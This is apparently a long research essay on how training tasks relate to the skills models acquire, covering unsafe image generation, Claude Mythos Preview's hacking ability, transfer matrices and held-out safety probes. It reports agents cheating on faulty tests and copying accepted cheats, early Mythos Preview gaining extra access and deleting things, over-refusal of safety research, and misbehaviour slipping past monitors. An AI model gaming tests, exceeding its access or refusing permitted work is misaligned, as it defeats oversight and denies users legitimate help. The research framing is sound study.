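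The classifier labeled 16.6% of the generator's images unsafe. Almost all of these came from the adversarial prompts, which produced unsafe images 18.3% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the innocent prompts. When the same generator was trained on the full collection, 20.6% of its images were unsafe, so removing every flagged picture had reduced the share of unsafe images by only about a fifth.

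An obvious objection is that the classifier had missed some unsafe pictures. Another is that the collection was unusual, since other image generators had produced its pictures. Friedrich and colleagues tested both by training the generator again on different collections:

| Training pictures | Number | Unsafe images produced |
|---|---|---|
| Full collection, 1.2% flagged as unsafe | 7.94 million | 20.6% |
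| Only pictures that one classifier passed | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| Only pictures that four classifiers all passed | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| Real web photographs that one classifier passed | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

The stricter filter discarded another 14.7% of the pictures but lowered the rate by only three percentage points, so missed pictures can explain only a small part of the result. Real photographs raised the rate. A second training run with a different random starting point came within 0.4 points of the original rate, and a model three times as large produced 16.3%.

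Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the generator probably composes unsafe images from safe parts. For example, a model that has learned to draw people, kitchen knives and spilled red paint may be able to draw a stabbing. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers ruled out other explanations but did not observe the model combining parts. Still, the differences between categories fit the idea. Adding unsafe pictures to the training collection consistently increased nudity and sexual content, which are hard to draw without having seen examples. It had no consistent effect on hateful or humiliating scenes, which a model can build by arranging ordinary people in unpleasant ways. O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering works well for specific facts is also consistent with this explanation.

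The generator also used a ready-made text encoder, which converts prompts into numbers. The encoder had not been trained on these pictures but had already learned about unsafe subjects. When Friedrich and colleagues replaced it with one whose developers had trained it to forget such subjects, the rate fell to 9.6%. Inspectors who looked only at the picture collection would have missed the encoder's contribution, so they also need to know what a learner inherits from earlier training.

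Some of the remaining images may be false alarms. On a smaller set of prompts, the clean model's rate fell from 33.5% a quarter of the way through training to 15.6% at the end. The rate should rise if the model is acquiring a skill, so the classifier was probably flagging badly formed pictures early on, and it may still have flagged a few at the end. However, all four classifiers found unsafe images in the clean model's output, at rates from about 9% to 19%. Friedrich and colleagues' result is good evidence that a generator can produce some unsafe images without having seen any, but the percentage depends on the classifier.

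This experiment tests inspection almost directly. In the strictest version, every training picture had passed inspection by four automated systems, but the model still produced unsafe images for more than one prompt in eight.

Friedrich and colleagues then trained the original clean model a little further, on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe. The rate of unsafe images rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the model better at drawing realistic pictures of every kind, including unsafe ones.

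### Dangerous skills that come with general ability

In Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation for the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. They write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skills to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which they say also made the model better at repairing security flaws.

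The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks and got part of the way in 29 other cases. In a broader test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 caused nothing worse than a moderately severe crash.

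The way Mythos Preview looks for vulnerabilities shows how it could have learned to find them from ordinary programming practice. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated computer, with a short request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and added debugging code where it needed more information. Programmers follow much the same steps when they fix ordinary bugs.

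One of the flaws the model found was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to. The number 65,535 marks parts that belong to no slice. A normal frame has only a few slices, but an attacker can create one with 65,536, so that a real slice has the number 65,535. The program then treats the empty entries as part of that slice, writes data outside its allotted memory and crashes. Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be hard to develop into a serious attack. Still, the understanding that lets a model find the flaw would help it equally to write a repair or to make a video file that crashes the program, and which it does depends on what the user asks for.

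Not everyone accepts Anthropic's explanation. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay by an outside researcher, suggests that most of the improvement came from direct reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, and argues that attacks are almost ideal for this kind of training. A program can check whether an attack has worked and reward the model without a human judge. The essay presents this as a guess, whereas Anthropic knows what it trained the model on. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's statement, and the word "explicitly" does not fully rule out training on tasks close to hacking, such as finding and repairing security flaws.

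If hacking skill comes with general ability, other companies' models should acquire it as they improve. Anthropic's Logan Graham expected this to take six to eighteen months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). It may have happened sooner. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that within months sceptics were pointing to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. This fits Anthropic's explanation, but it could also be because both companies trained their models on attacks.

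An inspector with access to the training tasks could settle the disagreement. If the essay is right, some of the tasks would reward successful attacks. If Anthropic is right, most would be ordinary programming and reasoning tasks of the kind developers use to train any coding model.

In the second case, the inspector would still have had little chance of predicting how good at hacking the model would become. Opus 4.6 was also a strong programmer, yet a month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Someone who knew that programming practice helps with hacking might have expected an improvement, but not the rise from two working attacks to 181 that Anthropic found by testing the model.

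### Changes in propensity

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (late 2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found that training examples can together teach a model to misbehave even when they look harmless to an automated monitor. This finding concerns propensity more than skill.

A model's behaviour can also change without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading language models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents were told not to write code that merely satisfied the tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible.

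In most of the experiments, Vaid used a single OpenAI model, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When this record included a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The rate among agents who saw a cheat fell to 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

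Vaid did not train any of the models, so the change depended on what each agent had read. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and the effect of changing only the label supports this. But many agents also copied rejected cheats, so the record may have given them some skill as well as the inclination to cheat, by showing them a method that worked. Inspecting the training tasks could not have revealed which agents would cheat, because honest and cheating agents were often copies of the same model with exactly the same training.

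## How far do skills carry over to tasks that were never trained?

The warehouse robot's tasks never reward moving a barrier, so whether it can move one depends on transfer, the change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Incidental skills such as box surfing show that learners can go beyond their tasks, but not how often practice at one thing helps with another. To measure that, researchers train a learner on one kind of task and test it on several others.

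### The transfer matrix

The usual experiment starts with several families of tasks and identical copies of one learner. Researchers train one copy on each family, then test every copy on every family. They also test a copy that has had none of this training, and subtract its scores:

transfer from A to B = score on B after training on A − score on B before training

The results form a grid called a transfer matrix, with a row for each training family and a column for each test family. Here is an invented one for the warehouse robot, scored by successes in 100 trials:

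| Training | Clearing boxes | Driving to a bay | Clearing barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Clearing boxes | +80 | +15 | +75 |
| Driving to a bay | −5 | +50 | −5 |

The copy that practised on boxes clears barriers 85% of the time, up from 10%. Practising on boxes also improved its driving, whereas practising driving made the other copy slightly worse at clearing boxes. The table has a column for barriers but no row, because the designers can test this skill without training a copy on it.

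### Uneven and one-sided transfer

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, measured transfer between six categories of visual puzzle. They trained a model that reads both images and text on all the environments in one category except two, and tested it on the two held-out environments from every category. Even the entries for a model's own category therefore come from environments it had not practised on. Scores are out of 100:

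| Training | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 3.6 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 36.7 | 7.5 |
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
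| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

Logic covers grid puzzles such as small sudokus, and Cognition covers tasks such as mentally rotating shapes and completing patterns. Training on Logic raised the Cognition score by 11.0 points, but training on Cognition raised the Logic score by only 5.8. Meng and colleagues infer a hierarchy in which some skills are prerequisites for others.

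Part of this apparent transfer may be because the Cognition tests were easier to improve on. Every kind of training improved Cognition scores, and training on the other five categories raised them by an average of 9.7 points, compared with 7.8 for Logic. Training on Puzzles or Algorithmic tasks also improved Logic scores slightly more than training on Logic did, which is odd if the model was learning logic. It may have learned something more general, such as how to give an answer in the form the grader expects. A copy trained only on the answer format would have been a useful control.

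Meng and colleagues also conclude that training on varied categories transfers broadly. When they add up each category's positive entries, Cognition comes first with 33.1, but half of that total is Cognition's effect on itself. Without each category's effect on itself, Algorithmic leads with 27.8, Cognition falls to fifth of six, and Geometry stays last.

Their second matrix, for four games, is more lopsided. Training on Minesweeper raised the score in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, from 0.3 to 45.3, while training on FrozenLake raised the Minesweeper score only from 1.1 to 7.6.

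Results in negotiation are similar. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained copies of a small language model in six environments, each scored from 0 to 1. Two involved haggling over a price (Craigslist and Marketplace), two involved dividing a set of items, and the other two involved negotiating a job contract and arranging a meeting. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, and training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.502. These were by far the largest gains in an environment the model had not trained in. But training on Marketplace also lowered the score for negotiating a job contract from 0.479 to 0.371.

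Hua and colleagues trained the model to imitate examples before using reinforcement learning on Craigslist, because it rarely discovered good opening offers by itself. The imitation step alone raised its average over all six environments from 0.389 to 0.460, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 0.474. Most of the overall improvement therefore seems to have come from the examples, which an inspector who looked only at the reinforcement learning tasks would have missed.

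### Training that lowers scores elsewhere

Negative entries are common in some matrices. In the negotiation study, practice at arranging meetings cut the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167 and the job interview score from 0.479 to 0.311. Meng and colleagues suggest that a learner can acquire a default strategy that works in training but fails elsewhere. For instance, geometry tasks may reward reading an answer off the picture, while an algorithmic task requires working through each step. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

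The most consistent losses come from Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model in one of four text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), laboratory experiments (SciWorld) and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They ran each experiment three times. These are the changes in success rate, in percentage points, for a model that had first practised on examples from every environment except Sokoban:

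| Training | Household | Shopping | Sokoban | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| Household | +60.6 | −7.8 | −4.3 | −8.0 |
| Shopping | −4.9 | +28.7 | −5.1 | −4.2 |
| Sokoban | −1.9 | −4.3 | +35.7 | −5.0 |
| Laboratory | −2.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +20.2 |

All twelve entries between different environments are negative. The size of the losses depended on what the model had learned before. When the model started without the practice examples, household training cut its shopping score from 34.4% to 15.2%, but its Sokoban score rose slightly.

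Liu and colleagues looked for properties that would explain which training environments did the least damage to other skills. The amount of information the model had to read at each step and the amount of planning a task required both seemed to matter. They measured the first in characters and the second by the average number of steps, counting a failure as the maximum of 50. Laboratory and Sokoban tasks scored fairly high on both measures and preserved other skills best. The model had about half as much text to read in household tasks, and shopping took fewer steps. How realistic an environment was did not explain the results.

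With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same ranking, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative. They tested the amount of information directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the model read. This raised the combined score on the other environments in all six comparisons, although a few individual scores fell. That is reasonable evidence that the amount of information matters, but they did not run a similar test for planning.

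Training on one task doesn't always harm other skills. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, with 124 billion parameters, to build web applications. Its scores on five other tests, including mathematics and following instructions, rose by 0.26 to 2.20 points. The larger model may have had more room to keep its old skills, but the tasks and training methods also differed, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

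### Surface likeness and shared structure

Transfer did not follow surface similarity here. Household and laboratory tasks both involve moving around rooms and handling objects through short text commands, yet household training lowered the laboratory score more than training on shopping or Sokoban did.

Shared structure looks like a better guide to whether a skill will carry over. The two haggling environments had different interfaces and opponents, but both rewarded the learner for capturing more of the gap between two prices. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), a study of four tasks in materials science, fits this too. It reports that training on one numerical prediction task helped with the other, while training on numerical tasks rarely helped with symbolic ones, or vice versa.

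Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a theory of why structure matters. A learner can reuse a skill when the same actions lead to the same relevant outcomes, even if the situations look different. By this standard, a barrier of any colour is almost the same as a box. But two squares that are close together on a map of a maze may have a wall between them, and a learner that treated them alike would make mistakes.

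Turning this idea into a method for predicting transfer is harder. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to describe 200 visual environments by the abilities they exercise. A language model divided recorded attempts into steps, such as identifying a target's position, and the researchers grouped these into 72 core abilities. They then chose 30 environments that covered all the abilities with little overlap. Training on these raised scores in unfamiliar environments by 40.3% relative to the starting model, compared with 2.2% for 30 environments spread evenly across human-defined categories.

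Besides using abilities, Zhu and colleagues avoided environments that pulled the model's parameters in opposite directions during training. When they dropped this check, the gain fell to 2.8%, hardly better than with the human categories. The list of abilities was therefore not enough without information about how this particular model responded to each environment.

### Could anyone forecast an entry?

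From the task descriptions alone, a reader could probably have guessed that training in either haggling environment would improve performance in the other. It would have been much harder to guess that training on arranging meetings would worsen a model's performance in job interviews, or that household chores would be the worst preparation for laboratory tasks.

Learners trained on the same tasks can differ in how well their skills transfer, and inspecting those tasks would not reveal the difference. In *SEAL*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 400 exercises in using software tools, then tested them in areas whose tools had never appeared in training. With ordinary reinforcement learning, success on retail customer service rose from 16.67% to 19.30%. With a method that added hints after errors and weighted each attempt by the kinds of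 mistake in it, success rose to 26.32%, even without hints during the test. Averaged over retail, airline and telecom tasks, the gains were about 1.1 and 4.7 percentage points, respectively.

The software around a model can also affect how far its skills carry over. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), a small model trained on a single kind of household task succeeded at a related, untrained task 6.5% of the time with one version of this software and 52.8% with a more informative version. Liu and colleagues found a comparable effect when they stopped their model from writing out its reasoning. In one comparison, the model learned household tasks slightly better without written reasoning, but it scored 0.8% on shopping instead of 15.2%. Both experiments changed the test conditions along with the training, so part of each difference may come from the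 test.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why overlap between tasks can't settle the matter. In its simplified model, reinforcement learning removes some of a learner's strategies and keeps the original proportions among those that remain. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task is then:

chance after training = original probability of the remaining strategies that work / original probability of all remaining strategies

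Suppose that before training, the robot responds to a blocked aisle by pushing the obstacle squarely 30% of the time, pushing it at a corner 20% of the time and waiting 50% of the time. Only a square push clears the aisle. If practice on boxes removes waiting but leaves both kinds of push in the same ratio, the robot's success rate rises to 30/50, or 60%. If it instead trains in a warehouse where other robots clear the aisles, it may learn only to wait, and its success rate would fall to zero. To predict the result, an inspector would need to know which strategies training favoured, which ones work on the new task, and how often the robot used each before training, but task descriptions give at best the first two.

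Examining a model's internal activity before training helps somewhat in predicting how its performance in other subjects will change. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a single concept. Before training the model, they showed it worked examples from the planned training, noted which features changed most, and measured how strongly other subjects involved those features. For training by imitation, this score had a correlation above 0.7 with how much performance in each subject later changed.

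That is impressive for a forecast made before training, but it predicts only the size of a change, not its direction. Direction hardly mattered in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments because nearly every score fell. They also calculated their main correlations on the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to make a correlation look stronger. For reinforcement learning, the method predicted poorly until they used features from the model after training, when a developer could just test the model.

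A fairer test of forecasting would ask people, or another model, to predict every entry of a matrix before anyone trains the learner. Most of the explanations in these studies came after the results, when it is easy to find a reason why training on chores should harm performance on laboratory tasks.

### What the matrices leave out

Many entries are too uncertain to interpret individually. Hu and colleagues ran each kind of training once. Hua and colleagues calculated their margins of error by testing the same trained model repeatedly, so those margins don't show how much a second training run would differ. In the materials study, most changes between tasks were within noise. The haggling result is large enough to take seriously, but a change of 0.1 points in the Graphs column of *Gym-V* means very little.

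The models are also few and mostly small. The negotiation, tool-use and four-environment studies used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. These models may transfer less or forget more than stronger ones would.

Most matrices come from training each copy on one family, whereas an automatic curriculum usually mixes many. *LatentGym* (2026) reports that training on every environment except one improved performance in each environment left out, by 14% on average. The order of training can matter too. Hua and colleagues used their matrix to put six rounds of training in a favourable order and reached an average score of 0.627, compared with 0.562 for an order designed to go against the matrix. A matrix can therefore be a useful guide to combined training, but the effect of that training isn't simply the sum of the matrix's entries.

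All of these skills are harmless. For a dangerous skill, an entry of zero might only mean that the model refused the task. A fall in score can also mislead, because a model may keep most of a skill and relearn the rest quickly.

The warehouse designers can avoid some of these problems because they need only the barrier column for their own robot, trained on its actual mixture of tasks, rather than a general theory of transfer or a whole matrix. The shared physics gives them good reason to expect a high number there, and they can measure it without rewarding the robot for moving barriers.

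## How is a probe environment built and kept out of training?

The warehouse designers could test the robot for the unsafe skill by blocking an aisle with a barrier and telling the robot to get past. Before relying on the result, they need to be sure that the robot can succeed only by moving the barrier and that it has never practised in that aisle. They also need other scores for comparison. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked on these problems between 2021 and 2023 for agents that play games in simulated worlds, and its methods are still a good starting point.

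### Unfamiliar players in familiar places

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well agents cope with partners and opponents they have never met. Each test, called a scenario, combines a physical setting with a group of other players. Learners can train in the setting as much as they like, but they don't meet those players until the test. In a setting called Clean Up, for instance, players earn reward by picking berries, which stop growing if the river gets too dirty. The test players include bots that clean the river only when others are cleaning it. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 settings and about 85 scenarios.

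Keeping the setting familiar makes the scores easier to interpret. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that agents should already know the map and the rules, because the aim is to isolate the effect of the social environment. If an agent then does badly, the new players are the likely cause. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the whole group's reward. In two coordination games, these agents did about as well as selfish agents in training, but their test scores were closer to those of a random agent. They had practised only with cooperative partners, and uncooperative players could exploit them.

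Researchers have since used the same design for language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the 2024 Concordia Contest, in which entrants developed their agents on one set of social scenarios and the organisers judged them on another.

The warehouse designers can follow the same principle by keeping the floor, controls and physics from training and changing only what stands in the aisle.

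### Generated tests and hand-written tests

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained in XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. A game gives each player a goal made up of simple conditions, such as "hold the purple sphere" or "see the opponent", and the player earns reward while the goal is met. A task consists of a world, a game and the other players.

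*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, a later DeepMind agent that trained in an expanded version of XLand. Its tasks had extra rules, which were sometimes hidden from the player. For example, two objects might vanish when they touched and a third appear in their place. The two projects tested their agents in similar ways:

| | XLand (2021) | AdA (2023) |
|---|---|---|
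| Generated test tasks | 1,678 pairs of world and game, each with 7 co-players (11,746 tasks) | 1,000 |
| Hand-written test tasks | 42 | 58 (30 for one player, 28 for more) |
| Tasks used to tune the training | 2,900 separate pairs of world and game | The hand-written tasks |
| Scores relative to | The best combination of agents trained so far | A copy of AdA trained further on the test tasks |

The generated tasks were meant to cover a wide range of challenges, which a purely random sample would have missed. For example, it would almost never include an XLand game in which the players can never score at the same moment. Stooke and colleagues therefore grouped games by how competitive and how balanced they were, and took equal numbers from each group. They chose worlds from different stages of an earlier training run to include both simple and complicated ones. They also used seven co-players,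 ranging from one that never moves to trained agents, because a task that is easy alongside an idle player may be hard against a skilled one.

It can be difficult to tell what skill a generated task requires, so both teams also wrote tasks by hand. In an XLand task called "Stop Rolling", the agent has to keep a sphere from rolling down a slope onto a red floor, without holding it. Most tasks in AdA's world involve lifting things, but in "Push, don't lift" hidden rules destroy any object the player lifts. The player has to work out that it can push the cubes with its body instead. If an agent succeeds at one of these tasks, an observer knows roughly what it has done.

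A safety probe needs to be this easy to interpret, but a few hand-written tasks are not enough. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, object that hand-designed test levels are arbitrary, so scores on them are weak evidence of general performance. The warehouse designers could keep their probes easy to interpret and still cover more situations by writing a few barrier probes by hand and generating several hundred variations of each, with different shelves, starting positions and barrier weights.

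### Keeping the generator away from the probe

With a fixed set of training tasks, designers can keep a probe out of training by leaving it out of the set. This doesn't work with an open-ended task generator, which may eventually produce the probe. If one layout in a million is a close copy of the blocked aisle, a generator that makes ten million layouts will produce about ten copies. An automatic curriculum can make this worse, because it may create many variants of a copy that the robot sometimes solves.

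A generator that makes tasks during training needs a rule to exclude the probe tasks. XLand's program compared each new game and world with those in the test and validation sets and rejected any match. It checked games and worlds separately, so the agent never trained on a test game in a different world, or on a different game in a test world. It also treated two games as the same if they differed only in the colours of the objects. Otherwise an agent could have practised fetching a yellow sphere and then received credit for a new skill when it fetched a purple one.

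AdA's designers created a pool of 25 billion training tasks in advance by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. To ensure that no test game was also a training game, they used rejection sampling, which means they drew tasks at random and discarded any that would cause an overlap. The test worlds also had layouts not used in training.

A rule against exact matches still allows near-copies. To exclude those as well, designers have to say how different two tasks must be, and for that they need a measure of distance. Stooke and colleagues define one for goals:

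distance = combinations of facts that satisfy only one of the two goals / all possible combinations of facts

The goals "hold the purple sphere" and "hold the purple sphere near the yellow cube" depend on two facts: whether the player is holding the sphere and whether the player is near the cube. Each can be true or false, which gives four combinations. In only one of them, when the player holds the sphere but is not near the cube, is one goal met and the other not, so the distance between the goals is 1/4. The distance between two games is the average of these distances over the players' goals.

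Stooke and colleagues write that they excluded from the validation set every game and world within a certain distance of the test set. However, their appendix describes only the rule against matches, and they don't give the minimum distance. Readers therefore can't tell how similar the closest validation task was to a test task.

A precise distance measure can also miss an important similarity between goals. Suppose one warehouse goal is to have a certain box out of the aisle and another is to have a certain barrier out of it. The goals disagree in two of the four combinations of box and barrier positions, so their distance is 1/2, twice the distance in the sphere example. Yet the robot achieves both with the same push. If the designers instead treated a barrier as a box of another colour, as XLand's matching rule might, the two goals would be identical. The rule would then reject every task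 about clearing boxes, and the robot could not learn its job.

What to exclude from training depends on what the designers want to find out. They want to know whether skill with boxes carries over to barriers, so they should leave the box tasks in training. Their existing restriction already bans rewards for moving barriers. They also need to make sure the robot hasn't learned a particular response to the probe's layout, such as always turning left at the third shelf. To prevent this, they can reject any training layout with the same shelf arrangement as the probe, even if it is mirrored, rotated or filled with different objects.

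Tests for language models are often public, so copies can end up in a model's training text. Many test designers include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find and remove documents containing the test. Anthropic used these strings to exclude public alignment tests from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, and says it built no close copies of its alignment tests for training. Filtering by canary string misses discussions of a test that leave the string out, so it works better for exact copies than for near ones.

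### Adjusting the training until the test looks good

A probe can influence training even if the learner never trains on it. Suppose the designers save 20 checkpoints of the robot, each of which moves a barrier 30% of the time. They test each one ten times and keep the one that succeeds least often. There is a 44% chance that at least one checkpoint will fail all ten trials and look safe, even though it is as likely to move a barrier as the others. The same can happen if the designers keep changing the training settings until the probe gives the result they want.

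AdA's hand-written tasks had a milder form of this problem. The designers kept the tasks out of training but used the scores on them to choose the training settings for their best agent. They then used the 30 single-player tasks to compare AdA with human players, so the comparison may favour AdA, though probably only slightly, since they say they did little tuning. XLand's designers avoided the problem. Their program adjusted the task generator to improve scores on a separate set of validation tasks, and they measured the final results on the test tasks.

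Contest entrants have a strong reason to tailor their agents to the test. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams competed on 51 held-out scenarios. The contest was meant to measure cooperation, but the winner used a hard-coded policy designed for particular settings. Top entries were also more likely to score well in scenarios that did not require cooperation, and Tešić and colleagues suspect that some teams had aimed for those scenarios. The organisers had kept the test players secret, but the teams knew the settings, which may have been enough for them to tailor their agents to the test.

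Developers of language models have a similar problem whenever they find a fault and try to fix it. If they train the model on the test that revealed the fault, it may learn to pass that test and behave as before elsewhere. Anthropic's April 2026 report describes how the company tries to avoid this by keeping three kinds of material apart:

| Material | What it consists of | How Anthropic uses it |
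|---|---|---|
| Oversight tests | Audits, and monitoring of training and real use | To find problems, but not to train the model or to compare possible fixes |
| Development tests | A simple, fixed test that recreates a problem | To compare possible fixes |
| Corrective training data | New examples that differ from both kinds of test | To train the model |

One model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between two sets of training data, which had taught the model to refuse requests written in a certain style. Anthropic corrected the imbalance without adding any examples of safety research, so if the model then refuses fewer of these requests, the reason can't be that it memorised the right answers.

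Anthropic did something similar after early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless actions during internal use. It added training environments that penalised behaviour such as gaining extra access or deleting things to get round an obstacle. It designed these environments to be unlike its tests and did not check them against any test during development. The environments also gave no reward for finishing the task, because such a reward might have taught the model to do the same things less visibly.

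Anthropic acknowledges that the separation is incomplete, because the oversight tests still determine which problems it works on. It also made an exception for some training examples, which it had filtered using the written reasoning of earlier models. Anthropic considers the overall risk of overfitting to its alignment tests low. That seems reasonable for a single round of fixes, but the risk may grow over many rounds. If developers fix every problem their oversight tests can detect, the remaining problems will mostly be ones the tests miss.

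### Choosing a score

XLand's designers had to compare agents across thousands of tasks with very different rewards. A simple average would have given too much weight to tasks with large rewards, so they first divided each score by an estimate of the best achievable score on that task. They then recorded each agent's lowest score, its median and every percentile in between, which gave 51 numbers. One agent counted as better than another only if it did at least as well on all 51 and better on at least one.

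This system rewards breadth. An agent that is excellent at 40% of games and scores zero on the rest has a median of zero, so it can't rank above an agent that does moderately well at everything. For the same reason, AdA's designers usually reported the 20th percentile. A 20th percentile of 0.5 means that the agent scores at least 0.5 on 80% of tasks.

Someone looking for an unsafe skill needs nearly the opposite. Here are two invented robots, each tested on ten barrier probes:

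| Robot | Average | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 95% of the time on one probe, never on the others | 9.5% | 0% | 95% |
| Succeeds 10% of the time on every probe | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The first robot looks slightly safer by average or median score. But in one probe it can move a barrier nearly every time, perhaps by pushing it with a box, and it could do the same whenever the warehouse resembled that probe. The designers should therefore report the highest score on any probe, along with the number of probes they tried.

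The highest score has its own bias, because it can result from luck. If a robot has a 10% chance of success on each of 1,000 probes and makes ten attempts at each, it will succeed four or more times on about 13 of them. Rutherford and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for an agent's worst levels. They tested each agent ten times on 10,000 random levels known to be solvable, then reran it on the levels where it did worst and reported only the second set of results. The warehouse designers can do the same with the probes where the robot did best.

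A raw success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how well other robots would do. An untrained robot might knock a barrier aside by accident, and even an expert might fail if the barrier is sometimes stuck. A common solution is to measure a floor and a ceiling, and to calculate where the learner falls between them:

relative score = (learner's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues used an agent that chose its actions at random to set a rough lower bound on scores. To estimate an upper bound, they trained new agents, called exploiters, directly on each test scenario. But the exploiters did not always score highest. In some games the test players were such strong opponents that an exploiter struggled to learn anything from them, whereas the ordinary agents had improved gradually against opponents of their own level. In games that required cooperation,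 the exploiters were too selfish to do well.

AdA's designers avoided the first of these problems by starting from a trained agent. They took a copy of AdA, trained it further on the test tasks and divided other agents' scores by the best reward it achieved. That reward isn't a true maximum, so an agent can score above 1 if it is lucky or better than the copy. They did not subtract a floor, which can matter for a goal such as staying out of an opponent's sight, because a player may achieve it by standing still.

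In simple environments, a program can calculate the highest possible reward. In *AUTOENV*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) had language models write 100 small test environments, each with code that does this. They also ran a weaker and a stronger model in each environment, and discarded those where the weaker one consistently did better, since the rewards there were probably close to random. Comparing models this way is a useful check on a new probe, but it could mislead in a test for dangerous skills, because the stronger model may score lower simply because it refuses more often.

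### A probe for the barrier

The warehouse designers build an aisle with shelves on both sides, a loading bay at the far end, and a safety barrier across the middle. They tell the robot to reach the bay. The robot succeeds if it gets there within two minutes and the barrier has moved at least half a metre.

This is not yet a good test of the skill. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that a test is invalid if a system without the ability in question can pass it. The barrier might move because the robot clips it on the way through a gap that the designers overlooked. Or the robot might fail because it can't find the bay, which would reveal nothing about barriers. The designers can check for such problems by running the same layout with different things in the aisle:

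| In the aisle | Why the designers include it |
|---|---|
| A barrier | To measure the skill |
| Nothing | To check that the robot can find and reach the bay |
| A wall that cannot move | To check that there is no other way through |
| A box of the same size and weight | To see whether the robot treats barriers differently from boxes |

In the versions without a barrier, the robot only has to reach the bay. The empty aisle is the most important comparison, because a robot that can't drive down it will also fail when a barrier is in the way. The wall would reveal the kind of weakness that Tešić and colleagues found in the Melting Pot contest, where agents could score well without the skill the organisers wanted to measure. For the box version, the designers could keep the barrier's exact shape and physics but give it a box's colour and label. Zhang and colleagues' system can make this kind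 of change automatically, because it stores an environment's rules separately from its appearance.

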